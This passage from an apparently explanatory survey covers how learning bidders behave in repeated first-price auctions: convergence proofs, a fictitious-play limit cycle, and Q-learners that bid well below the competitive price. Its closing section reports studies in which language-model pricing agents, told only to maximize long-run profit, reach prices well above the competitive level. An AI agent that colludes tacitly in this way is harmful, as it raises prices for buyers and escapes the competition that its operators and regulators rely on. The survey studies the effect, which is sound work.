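| Two | Both v − 1, or both v − 2 if no other value is as high as v − 1 | Approaches 1 | Settle if play goes to v − 1, but may not if it goes to v − 2 |
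| One | Usually w, with a rival at w − 1 | May not approach 1 | May not settle |

The results in the first two rows hold with probability 1 for any mean-based algorithm. The proof removes low bids one at a time, starting from zero. Suppose two bidders share the highest value, and a bidder's rival has practically stopped bidding below k. Let P(k) be the share of past rounds in which the rival bid k. The average payoff from bidding k + 1 exceeds the average payoff from bidding k by

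½(v − k − 2)P(k) + ½(v − k − 1)P(k + 1).

This is positive for every k up to v − 3 that the rival has been using, so both bidders learn to avoid 0, then 1, and so on up to v − 3.

The argument stops at v − 2. If the rival always bids v − 2, matching it earns 2 half the time and bidding v − 1 earns 1 every time, so the two bids are equally good and two bidders can stay at v − 2. With three bidders, a tie at v − 2 earns each 2 only a third of the time, so bidding v − 1 is better and they cannot stay there.

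The proof also relies on a bid that always has a positive expected payoff. A bidder with the highest value, v, can bid v − 1, and nobody will bid more, so at worst it ties. If its low bids keep losing, their average payoffs fall below that of v − 1 and it abandons them. A bidder with a lower value has no such bid, because the top bidder can beat any bid that would earn it a profit. Once it loses every round, all its bids average zero, so its past payoffs give it no reason to prefer one to another.

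Deng and colleagues illustrate this with values of 10, 7 and 7 and three follow-the-leader bidders. The top bidder bids 7 in every round. The other two repeat the pairs (6, 1), (1, 6) and (1, 1), which follow-the-leader allows because every bid open to them loses. In the (1, 1) rounds the top bidder could have won by bidding 2, so a third of all rounds are not in equilibrium. But a fixed bid of 2 would have earned it 8 in only a third of rounds, or about 2.7 on average, while bidding 7 earns 3, so 7 is still its best bid against the record. The seller collects 7 in every round, so the failure to converge does not reduce its revenue.

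In their simulations, bidders with values of 8 and 6 do change the price. Both use ε-greedy for 20,000 rounds.

1. The stronger bidder mostly bids 6, and the weaker one can win only when the stronger one happens to be bidding at random. Its best bid against random bids is 3.
2. With the rival at 3, the stronger bidder finds that 5 is enough and drops to it.
3. The weaker bidder returns to 5, ties, and wins half the time.
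4. The stronger bidder goes back to 6.

The stronger bidder earns 2 by bidding 6. By bidding 5 it earns 3 when the rival bids 3 and 1.5 when the rival also bids 5, so it prefers 5 whenever the rival has bid 5 in less than two thirds of past rounds. The weaker bidder's bid frequencies swing back and forth, and Deng and colleagues don't know whether these frequencies eventually stabilize. With multiplicative weights in the same auction, the stronger bidder seems to settle at 6 but the weaker one doesn't seem to.

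When two bidders tie for the highest value, their learning algorithm affects which equilibrium they reach. Deng and colleagues simulated two bidders who each valued the item at 4, running each algorithm 1,000 times for 2,000 rounds. Under ε-greedy, bids settled at 2 in 868 runs and at 3 in the other 132. Under multiplicative weights, they settled at 3 in all 1,000 runs.

Bidders' strategies can keep changing even when they are in equilibrium in nearly all rounds. As a theoretical counterexample, Deng and colleagues construct a mean-based algorithm for two bidders with values of 3 that, with positive probability, bids 1 in almost every round but returns to 2 infinitely often. The definition of mean-based allows this because the average payoff from bidding 1 stays ahead of that from bidding 2 by less than the margin Vγₜ.

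The speed of convergence is a bigger practical problem. With three top bidders, the proven upper bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with v, measured in bid steps, so it is too loose to be of much use for an item worth a dollar with bids in cents. The simulations converged in far fewer rounds than the bound, but nobody knows the true rate.

### If play converges, the seller gets the second price

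Kolumbus and Nisan give a conditional result for the case of a single top bidder. Two mean-based no-regret agents with values v ≥ w bid in steps of ε. If their long-run bid frequencies converge to one joint distribution, the agent with value v wins almost always and pays w on average, to within a few bid steps.

The proof uses a stricter kind of coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), called co-undominated. Here a bid is weakly dominated if some other bid does at least as well against every bid the rival still uses and better against at least one. Mean-based agents that converge cannot keep using such a bid, because its average payoff falls steadily behind. They therefore can't end up in the low-price equilibrium in which both bidders always match each other at 0, 46, 64 or 73 cents. In that equilibrium, a bid of one cent weakly dominates a bid of 0, because it does better when the rival bids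 0 and no worse otherwise.

The price must be near w by the same reasoning. Each agent has a lowest bid that it keeps using. Suppose the stronger agent's is well below w.

- If the two lowest bids are equal, either agent would do better by adding one step.
- If one agent's lowest bid is below the other's, it never wins, and that agent would do better by going one step above its rival's lowest bid.

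In both cases an agent is using a weakly dominated bid, which cannot last. The stronger agent also has no reason to bid more than one step above w, since its rival never bids more than w.

Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that the price result holds even without assuming convergence, at least for multiplicative weights. In their simulations the agents converged to the second-price outcome, both with values of 1 and 0.5 and with equal values, though convergence with equal values was perhaps the slowest in any of their simulations. The ε-greedy bidders in Deng and colleagues' simulation cycle, but this is compatible with the conjecture because the price mostly moves between 5 and 6 and the weaker bidder's value is 6.

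The result depends on first-price payment. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that two multiplicative-weights agents in a second-price auction also settle, but at a lower price. With values of 1 and 0.5, the stronger agent ends up bidding uniformly between 0.5 and 1, the weaker one keeps using all its bids from 0 to 0.5, and the average price is about 0.27. Once the stronger agent wins every round, all the weaker one's bids earn it zero, so it stops learning. The stronger one pays its rival's bid, so it gains nothing by lowering its own. In a first-price auction, a winner that bids too much gains by bidding less, and it lowers its bid until the rival's bids can affect who wins again.

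### Gradient ascent

Online gradient ascent is another simple no-regret learner. It stores a probability for every bid and updates the whole list x after each round:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + ηₜgₜ].

Here gₜ lists what each bid would earn on average against the rivals' current probabilities, ηₜ is the step size, and Π replaces the result with the nearest valid list of probabilities (nonnegative and adding up to 1).

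Suppose the item is worth $1, the possible bids are 0, 25, 50 and 75 cents, and the bidder and its one rival each choose all four with equal probability. The bids would earn 12.5, 28.1, 31.3 and 21.9 cents on average. If each bid's probability rises one percentage point for every cent it earns, the four probabilities total more than 100 percent. Subtracting 23.4 points from each gives the nearest probabilities that total 100 percent, which are about 14, 30, 33 and 23 percent.

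If the subtraction would make a probability negative, the algorithm sets it to zero, which erases how badly that bid had done. The bid can therefore return much sooner than under multiplicative weights, so gradient ascent is not mean-based. It can even keep using a bid that does worse than another whatever the rivals do, so the proofs for mean-based learners do not apply to it.

Ahunbay and colleagues proved in June 2026 that the seller still gets about the second price. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ be the two highest values, in bid steps. If those two buyers use gradient ascent with step sizes that make their regret per round vanish, then over time

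- average welfare, meaning the winner's value, is at least v₁ − 2, and
- average revenue is at least v₂ − 2.

All other buyers can bid however they like, as long as they bid less than their own values. If v₁ is at least two steps above v₂, average welfare approaches v₁ and average revenue approaches v₂. (The informal version of the theorem requires three steps.) If bids are in whole cents and two buyers both value the item at $1, the seller gets at least 98 cents on average. Unlike earlier theorems for gradient ascent, this one does not require at least three buyers to share the highest value.

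### How the proof removes low bids

The proof shows that the top buyer almost always bids v₂ − 2, v₂ − 1 or v₂, which directly gives the revenue bound. The same result gives the welfare bound when v₁ is within a step of v₂, because any winner must have bid at least v₂ − 2 and so must value the item at v₂ − 1 or more.

Like Deng and colleagues' proof, this one eliminates the low bids one at a time. Let ℓ be the lowest bid that the top buyer still uses. Ahunbay and colleagues construct a function of the two buyers' bid probabilities. As the buyers follow their gradients, the function's rate of increase is at least the probability that the top buyer bids ℓ. Because the function has a fixed maximum, the average of that probability over time must shrink to zero. With the usual step sizes, the sum of the probability over T rounds grows no faster than √T.

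The function has two parts. The first rises when the top buyer gains by moving probability from ℓ to higher bids. The second rises when the second buyer gains by moving probability from bids of ℓ or less to higher bids. When the top buyer bids ℓ, at least one part must rise.

- If the second buyer bids more than ℓ, the top buyer loses the item and would gain by bidding more.
- If the second buyer bids less than ℓ, the top buyer is content because it wins cheaply. But the second buyer gets nothing and would gain by bidding more, and the proof gives this enough weight to outweigh the top buyer's preference for staying.
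- If both bid ℓ, each wins half the time and earns (v − ℓ)/2 on average, where v is its own value.

The hard case is the tie at ℓ, where two buyers each earn (v − ℓ)/2. If one of them spread its probability evenly over all the bids between ℓ and its value, it would win every time, but its average profit would still be (v − ℓ)/2, so neither buyer gains from such a move. The useful quadratic functions in earlier work on gradient ascent allow only even spreads, so they cannot rule out the tie. Ahunbay and colleagues add a cubic term, which tilts the second buyer's move towards ℓ + 1, the lowest bid that breaks the tie. With three buyers tied at ℓ, each earns only (v − ℓ)/3, so an even spread is already an improvement. This is why the earlier theorems needed three top buyers.

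The theorem is about averages over time and does not guarantee that the current bids settle. The top buyer could keep moving among its three remaining bids forever, and low bids could keep recurring if they became rare enough. For two buyers with equal values v, no proof could rule out either v − 1 or v − 2, because both are equilibria.

Two other gaps separate the theorem from practice. The constants in the proof grow exponentially with v₂, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long a seller would have to wait. The buyers also update against their rivals' current probabilities, whereas a real advertiser would see at most the bids its rivals placed.

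### Learners without swap regret

Earlier work showed that every correlated equilibrium of a one-item first-price auction gives the seller about the second-highest value, but not how soon learning bidders produce that revenue. There is now an explicit bound on this time for bidders with no swap regret, who approach a correlated equilibrium.

Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, scale values to lie between 0 and 1 and divide the range into k bid steps. If no bidder could gain more than ε per round by swapping bids, revenue is at least

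v₂ − 3/k − (a constant) × εk².

With the best algorithm that works against arbitrary rivals, average revenue comes within a few bid steps plus about ε of v₂ after on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds. Extending the earlier proofs would have given a bound on the number of rounds that grows faster than any power of k.

The new bound is still enormous. With a hundred bid steps and ε equal to one step, k⁵/ε² is 10¹⁴, and a platform running one auction every millisecond would need more than 3,000 years to run that many. If all bidders use particular algorithms that learn faster against each other, the bound falls to roughly k²n/ε for n bidders, or about two million auctions for two bidders. Both figures ignore constant factors. In Ipsen and Skoulakis's simulations, bidders reached the second price faster than the analysis guarantees.

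### A limit cycle with private values

In all these results, each bidder's value stays the same from one auction to the next. In many ad auctions, a bidder's value instead changes with who is viewing the page, and its rivals can't see that value. A bidder's strategy then specifies how to bid for each value it might have. Feng and colleagues proved convergence for one such case, in which two mean-based bidders draw values uniformly between 0 and 1 and start with a stage of random bidding. They converge to the equilibrium, where each bids half its value.

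*On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) gives a very small auction where learning fails. Two bidders independently value the item at $1 with probability one third and at nothing with probability two thirds. They can bid 0, 10, 20 or 30 cents, and a coin toss settles ties. A bidder who values the item at nothing always bids 0. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder who values it at $1 bids 10, 20 or 30 cents with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, and each of these bids earns about 65 cents on average.

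The bidders learn by fictitious play, an older name for what is essentially follow-the-leader. Heymann analyzes a continuous-time version in which both bidders use the same strategy.

The best response goes from 10 to 20 to 30 cents and then back to 10, which makes a small saw-tooth. The cause is similar to the one in the two-slot auction, where an advertiser could drop to the lower slot. A single item normally offers no such fallback, but here the rival's value is often 0, so a bidder who doesn't want to compete at 30 cents can bid 10 and still win in those cases.

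To see whether the cycle dies out, Heymann looks at the moments when the best response changes from 10 to 20 cents. At those moments, let s be 60 times the difference, in dollars, between what the 20-cent and 30-cent bids would earn. In equilibrium all three bids earn the same, so s is 0. Integrating the dynamics through one loop gives the value of s at the next such moment:

P(s) = 12s/(9s + 2).

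This is a return map. Its slope at s = 0 is 6, so a small deviation from equilibrium grows about sixfold with every loop. Starting from s = 0.01, successive loops give 0.06, 0.27, 0.74, 1.02, 1.10 and 1.11. The map's only other fixed point is s = 10/9, where its slope is 1/6. Small deviations from that point shrink by a factor of about six per loop, so it corresponds to a stable limit cycle. Heymann's simulations of ordinary round-by-round fictitious play reach the same cycle both from a generic starting point and from the equilibrium itself.

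The formulas for the three legs of the loop also give its timing. Each loop takes the same amount of continuous time, which corresponds to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so by the end of a loop six times as many rounds have passed as when it began. The table follows one loop that starts at round 1,000, for a bidder with a value of $1.

| Round | Best response from then on | Past share of 10¢ | Past share of 20¢ | Past share of 30¢ |
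|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20¢ | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 1,556 | 30¢ | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| 3,778 | 10¢ | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| 6,000 | 20¢ | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Equilibrium | any of the three | 31% | 23% | 46% |

The next loop ends at round 36,000 and the one after at 216,000. The long-run frequencies never converge, so play doesn't settle even when averaged over time.

Both bidders make the same bid whenever both value the item. Over one loop of the cycle, the seller averages 11.1 cents per auction, slightly less than the 12.5 cents in equilibrium.

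### Changing what a tie pays

Heymann then changes only the rule for ties, so that both bidders get a payoff of zero when they bid the same amount. Under this rule, fictitious play always converges to a Nash equilibrium of the modified auction. The proof covers two bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution, with any finite set of values and bids. It also requires every bidder to bid below its value. This excludes the example's value of 0, but raising that value to 5 cents meets the requirement without changing anyone's best bid.

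Under the new rule, a bid's payoff depends only on how often the rival bids less. In the example, the 10-cent bid beats only rivals with a value of 0, so it always earns 60 cents on average. The 20-cent and 30-cent bids earn more only if rivals with a value of $1 often bid lower. If many bidders move to 30 cents, the payoffs of 20 and 30 fall and bidders return to 10. When a coin toss breaks ties, a bid also earns something against rivals who make the same bid, so 30 cents stays attractive for longer after many bidders have moved there.

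The proof works upwards from the lowest value. Bidders with that value settle on one bid. Once their bids are stable, bidders with the next value settle on a block of neighboring bids, and so on.

Heymann presents this as a way to compute equilibria, not as a rule for real auctions. The strategies it finds are nearly an equilibrium of the ordinary auction when no single bid is very common. In the example, a bid of 0 is very common, and Heymann's general bound allows a bidder to gain up to 33 cents by deviating. But a bidder in the ordinary auction could actually gain only about half a cent against the modified auction's equilibrium probabilities of 25, 32 and 43 percent.

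The counterexample has four possible bids, ten cents apart, so ties are far more common than on an ad exchange with one-cent steps. Its bidders also use fictitious play, which is not a no-regret learning rule. Heymann shows that equilibrium can be unstable for a natural learning rule in a one-item auction, but not that multiplicative weights or gradient ascent would cycle there.

### Gradient learners with private values

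In simulations with private values, gradient learners usually end up close to equilibrium, though the general theory doesn't guarantee it. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, published in October 2026 by Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, offers an explanation.

When values and bids are continuous, two bidders who draw their values from the same distribution have a unique equilibrium. Each bids its rival's expected value, given that the rival's value is lower than its own. No-regret learning only leads to the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs), adapted to private values. If the cumulative distribution of values is strictly concave, so that low values are more common than high ones, that set shrinks to the unique equilibrium as the bid steps get finer. If high values are more common, the set can stay large however fine the steps.

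Gradient ascent avoids more kinds of regret than a learner must avoid to count as no-regret. For a bidder with a given value, there are two kinds of extra comparison.

- Take any set of bids, and each time the bidder used one of them, replace it with a random choice among all the other bids. If the set contains every bid but one, this is ordinary regret.
- Arrange some of the bids in a ring, and replace each with a coin toss between its two neighbors.

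A semicoarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution of bids from which no such change would be profitable. It must satisfy more conditions than a CCE but fewer than a correlated equilibrium. Bürgermeister and colleagues prove that the time averages of gradient learners with private values can approach only these equilibria.

They then calculate how far such a distribution can be from the true equilibrium. The conditions are linear, so a standard optimization program can search the whole set for the worst case. They study values whose probability of being below x is x², so high values are more common, and the equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value. With n steps between 0 and 1, the average squared distance from the equilibrium bid is at most about 1/(10n). For an item worth up to $1, bids are therefore typically within about 7 cents of the equilibrium with 20 steps of 5 cents, and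 within about 6 cents with 30 steps. The set of CCEs for the same auction is visibly more spread out.

The shrinking is a numerical finding for two bidders and at most 30 steps, without a proof that it continues. The program for 30 steps already has about 180,000 variables. The theorem about time averages assumes that bidders know the exact expected payoff of every bid, whereas real bidding software has to estimate it from a sample of auctions. Like the theorem for fixed values, it does not imply that the current strategies stop moving.

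The set shrinks slowly when the distribution of values is strongly tilted towards high values or concentrated around one point. An auction between two bidders whose values are almost always the same is close to the fixed-value auction with two equal buyers, where bidding evenly over a range of higher bids earns exactly as much as a tie. The comparisons behind semicoarse equilibrium come from the same quadratic functions that could not settle the fixed-value case. Ahunbay and colleagues needed a cubic function to settle it, and nobody has yet extended their method to private values.

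## Q-learning and language-model bidders: low bids and irregular cycles

With one item for sale, no-regret and gradient learners usually push the price up to about the second-highest value. If two such bidders both value the item at $1, the winner should end up paying nearly $1. If they use Q-learning instead, the winner can end up paying about $0.25 after a million auctions.

### How a Q-learner bids

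A Q-learner keeps one number for each possible bid. Q(b) estimates how much it will earn from now on if it bids b in this auction and then goes back to whichever bid looks best. After bidding b and earning u, it updates that one number:

new Q(b) = (1 − η) × old Q(b) + η × [u + δ × max Q],

where max Q is the largest of its current estimates. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts, so at 0.99 a dollar in the next auction is worth 99 cents now.

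Like the ε-greedy bidders in Deng and colleagues' simulations, the agent usually places the bid with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, called the exploration rate, it bids at random.

Suppose two agents value an item at $1, both bid 25 cents and a coin toss breaks the tie. Each earns 37.5 cents per auction on average. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, each agent's estimate of the value of bidding 25 cents settles at 0.375/(1 − 0.99) = $37.50. A bid of 30 cents would always win and earn 70 cents, so its true value is 0.70 + 0.99 × 37.50, or about $37.83. But if an agent's estimate for 30 cents is an outdated $35 and the learning rate η is 0.05, one try raises it only to $35.14. The agent has to try 30 cents 43 times before its estimate for that bid exceeds its estimate for 25 cents.

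Q-learning provably finds the best course of action for a single agent in an environment that doesn't change. When two Q-learners bid against each other, the environment does change, because the payoff from a bid depends on a rival that is also learning. An estimate that was right when the agent last tried a bid may be badly wrong now, and the agent won't correct it until it tries the bid again.

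### A quarter of the competitive price

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, put two such agents in repeated auctions for one item that each valued at $1. They could bid from 5 to 95 cents in 5-cent steps. The agents learned only from their own payoffs, with η at 0.05 and δ at 0.99. Their starting estimates were higher than any bid could earn, so they tried every bid early on. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted a million auctions.

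Under second-price rules, both agents ended up bidding 95 cents in every run. Under first-price rules, they also ended up bidding the same amount as each other, but that amount varied widely between runs, and the seller's average revenue was 24 cents.

Banchio and Skrzypacz describe 95 cents as the only equilibrium under both rules. But in the first-price auction, it is also an equilibrium for both bidders to bid 90 cents, just as two bidders with the same value could stay two steps below it in Deng and colleagues' auctions. A bid of 24 cents is far below either equilibrium bid.

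One reason to doubt this result is that the agents explored very little and may have settled simply because they stopped exploring. The exploration rate started at 2.5 percent and shrank as 0.025 × e^(−0.0002t), where t counts the auctions. Each agent therefore made about 125 random bids in a million auctions, nearly all in the first 25,000. On average, that is six or seven random tries of each possible bid, compared with the 43 tries in the example above.

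Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this with a run of 100 million auctions in which the exploration rate stayed at 0.1 percent. In the first-price auction, the agents still bid low most of the time, but they no longer settled and instead moved irregularly between several pairs of low bids. An agent could not have stayed at one low bid, because its rival would have learned to bid one step more.

They then tested four explanations for the gap between the two payment rules.

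- A second-price auction has a bid that is best whatever the rival does, and a first-price auction doesn't. When the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, no such bid existed, but the agents still bid competitively as long as most of the weight was on the losing bid.
- In a first-price auction, only a limited range of higher bids earns more than a tie, so random experiments might miss it. Restricting the experiments to one step up or down left the results about the same.
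- The agents might have trouble finding low bids in a second-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz started both agents at 40 cents, with ten times as much exploration. Second-price bids climbed back to the competitive level and first-price bids stayed low.
- A first-price winner saves money by coming down to one step above its rival, while a second-price winner pays the same whatever it bids. So when one agent outbids the other and the two later meet at a common bid, they tend to meet lower under first-price rules. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial pull towards lower bids, second-price agents also ended up below the competitive level.

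The last explanation fits best, though a pull that the experimenters built in is weaker evidence than one that arises by itself.

The bids don't fall all the way to 5 cents. While both agents are still bidding more or less at random, a 5-cent bid hardly ever wins, so the agents rate it poorly. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added some negative bids, which amount to staying out of the auction, a 5-cent bid won almost 30 percent of the time against a random rival, and the agents ended up at the lowest bids more often.

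### How two learners fall into step

Nineteen possible bids per agent are too many to analyze exactly. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) works out the mechanism in a game with two actions. Each player has $2 and can either keep it or put it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they contributed.

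With g at 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if both keep their money. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other $3.80. Keeping the money pays 20 cents more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to keep it. Yet Q-learners with an exploration rate of 10 percent invest most of the time when g is high, and their play follows a recurring sequence.

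1. Both agents invest. Now and then one of them keeps its $2 at random and earns $3.80, so its estimate for keeping creeps upwards.
2. At some point that estimate passes its estimate for investing, and the agent starts keeping its money in nearly every round. The other agent now earns $1.80 from investing. Its estimate for investing drops, and soon it keeps its money too.
3. Both now earn $2. They update their estimates for keeping in almost every round, so these fall quickly.
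4. Their estimates for investing barely move, because each agent invests in only about 5 percent of rounds. Those estimates still reflect the period when both invested.
5. Investing looks better again to both agents at nearly the same time, and both go back to it. Neither has learned how badly investing does against a rival that keeps its money.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but each one's payoff depends on what both do, so their estimates go wrong in the same direction at the same time and they change their actions almost together. The agents cannot punish each other because they keep no record of each other's actions.

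More exploration would break the coupling, because the agents would notice sooner that the estimate for investing is out of date. If both start with the same estimates, the mathematical approximation that Banchio and Mantegazza use gives a threshold of

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

Above this exploration rate, the agents always learn to keep their money. Below it, the outcome depends on their starting estimates. The threshold is a little under 10 percent when g is 1.1 and two thirds when g is 1.8. Studies of Q-learning in games usually use exploration rates of 10 percent or less. The formula for how the agents divide their time implies that with g at 1.8 and 10 percent exploration, they favor investing about 99 percent of the time.

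When the starting estimates differ, the approximation becomes chaotic, so the cycles never repeat exactly, though they stay within a limited region and have similar averages. This irregularity differs from the uneven peaks in Overture's records, which came from advertisers and software reacting to bids they could see.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders go through the same steps. Suppose both agents bid 30 cents and one of them learns that 35 always wins. The other starts losing, tries other bids and eventually also arrives at 35. Each then wins half the time, as before, but pays 5 cents more per win. Their estimates for 35 fall, while at least one agent's estimate for 30 still mostly reflects the period when 30 won half the auctions, so sooner or later both try lower bids again.

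Banchio and Mantegazza also apply the idea to a model of keyword auctions, where coupled algorithms learn to divide the keywords between them.

### What feedback changes

Coupling depends on agents updating some estimates much more often than others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if all players keep exploring a little, an agent that updates all its estimates at the same speed learns its dominant action in any game that has one. One way to get equal speeds is to tell the agent what each action it didn't take would have earned.

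In a first-price auction, an agent that knows the highest rival bid can work out what each of its possible bids would have earned. Banchio and Skrzypacz reran their simulations with agents that knew that bid and updated every estimate after every auction. An agent that has lost to a bid of 35 now learns that 30 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 30 drops immediately. In 500 runs, bids ended up at or near the competitive level.

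The bids in these runs still resembled an Edgeworth cycle, climbing step by step towards the top. Occasionally both agents experimented at once and met at a lower bid, and the climb started again. Feedback therefore restored most of the seller's revenue, but some movement in the bids remained.

When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price payment in 2019, it began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz take this as support for their account, though the change alone doesn't show that Google intended to prevent low bids, or that the feedback prevented them. They also point out that feedback could backfire, because agents that remember recent bids could use it to notice when a rival departs from a low price, and to respond.

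### Starting estimates and the choice of algorithm

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids and then changed the agents' settings. They used the same auction and ran each setting 100 times, with 500,000 rounds per run.

| Starting estimates | Discount factor δ | Exploration rate | First-price bids |
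|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for every bid | 0.99 | 2.5%, shrinking | Low |
| $100 for every bid | 0.25 | 2.5%, shrinking | Higher, closer to equilibrium |
| $100 for every bid | 0.99 | 2.5%, constant | Keep cycling, often back to low bids |
| Zero for every bid | 0.99 | 2.5%, constant | Settle at the equilibrium |

The last two rows differ only in the starting estimates, yet one pair of agents cycles and the other settles. Bichler and colleagues suggest that high estimates make low bids more stable, so the algorithm can get stuck bidding low.

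The discount factor δ matters for a related reason. When two agents tie at 25 cents, outbidding the rival by one step gains 32.5 cents. With δ at 0.99, this is less than 1 percent of the $37.50 estimated value of a tie, so a small error in an old estimate can hide it. With δ at 0.25, the estimate is only 50 cents, and the gain is easy to detect. A high discount factor is of no real use to these agents, because without memory they can't plan around the rival's reactions.

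Other algorithms mostly did better. Two agents using Exp3, a no-regret learner for bidders who see only their own payoffs, reached equilibrium quickly. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 agent also reached equilibrium, but more slowly. The main exception was UCB1, which adds a bonus to the average payoff of rarely tried bids and then picks the bid with the highest total. Two UCB1 agents ended up with low bids, much like the original Q-learners.

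Bichler and colleagues conclude that low bids are the exception and that markets with a mixture of algorithms always converge. In their own results, however, some pairings of Q-learners with UCB1 or ε-greedy agents also stayed below equilibrium. A mixture is also not a safe assumption, because many advertisers use bidding tools that the platform supplies, and rivals in the same auction may well be running the same algorithm.

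They also show that low bids can be an equilibrium if bidders maximize something other than profit. Many firms that bid for advertisers aim for the highest return on investment, meaning profit per dollar spent. Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and $1 and the minimum bid is 5 cents. In equilibrium, a bidder whose value is $1 bids about 50 cents if it maximizes profit, but only 25 cents if it maximizes return on investment. With these objectives, the first-price auction earns less than the second-price auction even though everyone is bidding optimally. In simulations with three bidders, Exp3 agents also learned to bid this way.

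### The number of bidders and the kind of bidder

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) used factorial experiments, which vary many factors together and estimate each one's effect averaged over the others. The first experiment had ten factors, including the payment rule, the number of bidders, the learning rate, the discount factor and a minimum bid. It covered 512 combinations, each run twice for 100,000 auctions.

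Later experiments gave the bidders values that changed from auction to auction and replaced Q-learning with other methods. LinUCB and Thompson sampling use information available before the auction to estimate what each bid will earn. Pacing agents adjust their bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions. The table shows how much revenue changed, as a percentage of the average in each experiment.

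| Bidding method | From two bidders to four | From second-price to first-price |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | +21% | +1% (not significant) |
| Q-learning, changing values | +24% | −12% |
| LinUCB, changing values | +57% | −21% |
| Thompson sampling, changing values | +21% | −9% |
| Budget pacing, adjusting a price on spending | +54% | +9% |
| Budget pacing, correcting the spending error | +37% | +25% |

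First-price payment lowers revenue with most learning agents but raises it with agents that pace a budget. A platform that chose its rules based on evidence from Q-learners could therefore lose money if its advertisers mostly used pacing software.

Rawat concludes that the number of bidders and the tightness of budgets matter far more than the algorithms' settings. Most of the experiments support this, though less clearly than the wording suggests. With Q-learners and fixed values, going from two bidders to four raised revenue by about 17 cents on an item worth $1, while raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by 9 cents. In the first pacing experiment, whether the agents maximized value or profit made a larger difference than the number of bidders.

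Some of the revenue gain from extra bidders is also unrelated to learning. If each bidder's value is drawn independently and uniformly between $0 and $1, equilibrium revenue rises from about 33 cents with two bidders to 60 cents with four. The fixed-value experiment is more informative about learning, because two bidders should already bid nearly the full value in equilibrium.

That experiment is also the hardest to reconcile with Banchio and Skrzypacz. Rawat's first-price auctions earned 82 cents on average, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's earned 24. Half of Rawat's auctions had four bidders and half had a minimum bid of 50 cents, which explains part of the gap. Exploration probably explains much of the rest. Rawat's agents began by bidding entirely at random and gradually reduced this over 90,000 auctions, so those with a simple exploration rate each made tens of thousands of random bids,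 compared with about 125 for Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents.

The two studies also disagree about feedback. Rawat estimated that first-price agents that updated only the bid they had placed brought in about 3 cents more than agents that updated every bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz found a large effect in the opposite direction. Rawat's experiments can't explain the difference because they relate settings to outcomes and, by design, don't examine what happens inside the agents.

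### Collusion or incomplete learning

Economists usually explain tacit collusion by the threat of retaliation. Each bidder keeps its bids low because it expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't. A Q-learner without memory can't keep its bids low for this reason. If its rival kept bidding 25 cents, it would learn to bid 30.

The difference between payment rules also doesn't fit the idea that threats keep bids low. Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate that patient bidders could sustain low bids about equally well under first-price and second-price rules by threatening to return to competition. Taking turns to win would be easier under second-price rules. Yet their agents bid low only under first-price rules.

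An agent that ties at 25 cents earns 37.5 cents per auction, but it could have earned 70 cents against the same rival bids by always bidding 30. Its regret is therefore 32.5 cents per auction, so the seller can't rely on results for no-regret learners here. Both agents have learned badly in this sense, and each would profit from a better algorithm as long as its rival didn't change. The strong effect of starting estimates and exploration also suggests that they have learned badly.

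More time may not fix the problem, although the term "incomplete learning" implies that it would. In the run of 100 million auctions, the agents never stopped exploring and still bid low. Their mistakes sustain each other, and both agents earn more than they would in equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling is a form of collusion because, from the outside, its results look the same as those of a cartel that can't perfectly monitor its members.

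Rawat uses the term "bid suppression" for low bids without distinguishing their causes. That is sensible for measuring what a seller loses, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. Telling bidders the winning bid helps if their bids are low because of outdated estimates, but not if they are correctly pacing a budget, and it could make things worse if they can retaliate.

### Language models as bidders

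Retaliation is more plausible with language models than with Q-learners, because language models can take past auctions into account, reason about what a rival will do and start bidding sensibly without thousands of practice rounds.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mainly studies sellers. Two language models each set the price of a product over many periods. After each period, each model received both prices and its own sales. The models were instructed in ordinary language to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars. They couldn't communicate and weren't told that their rival was a computer. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

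In August 2026 Fish and colleagues reported that the pricing results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, so using a more capable model did not eliminate the high prices. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

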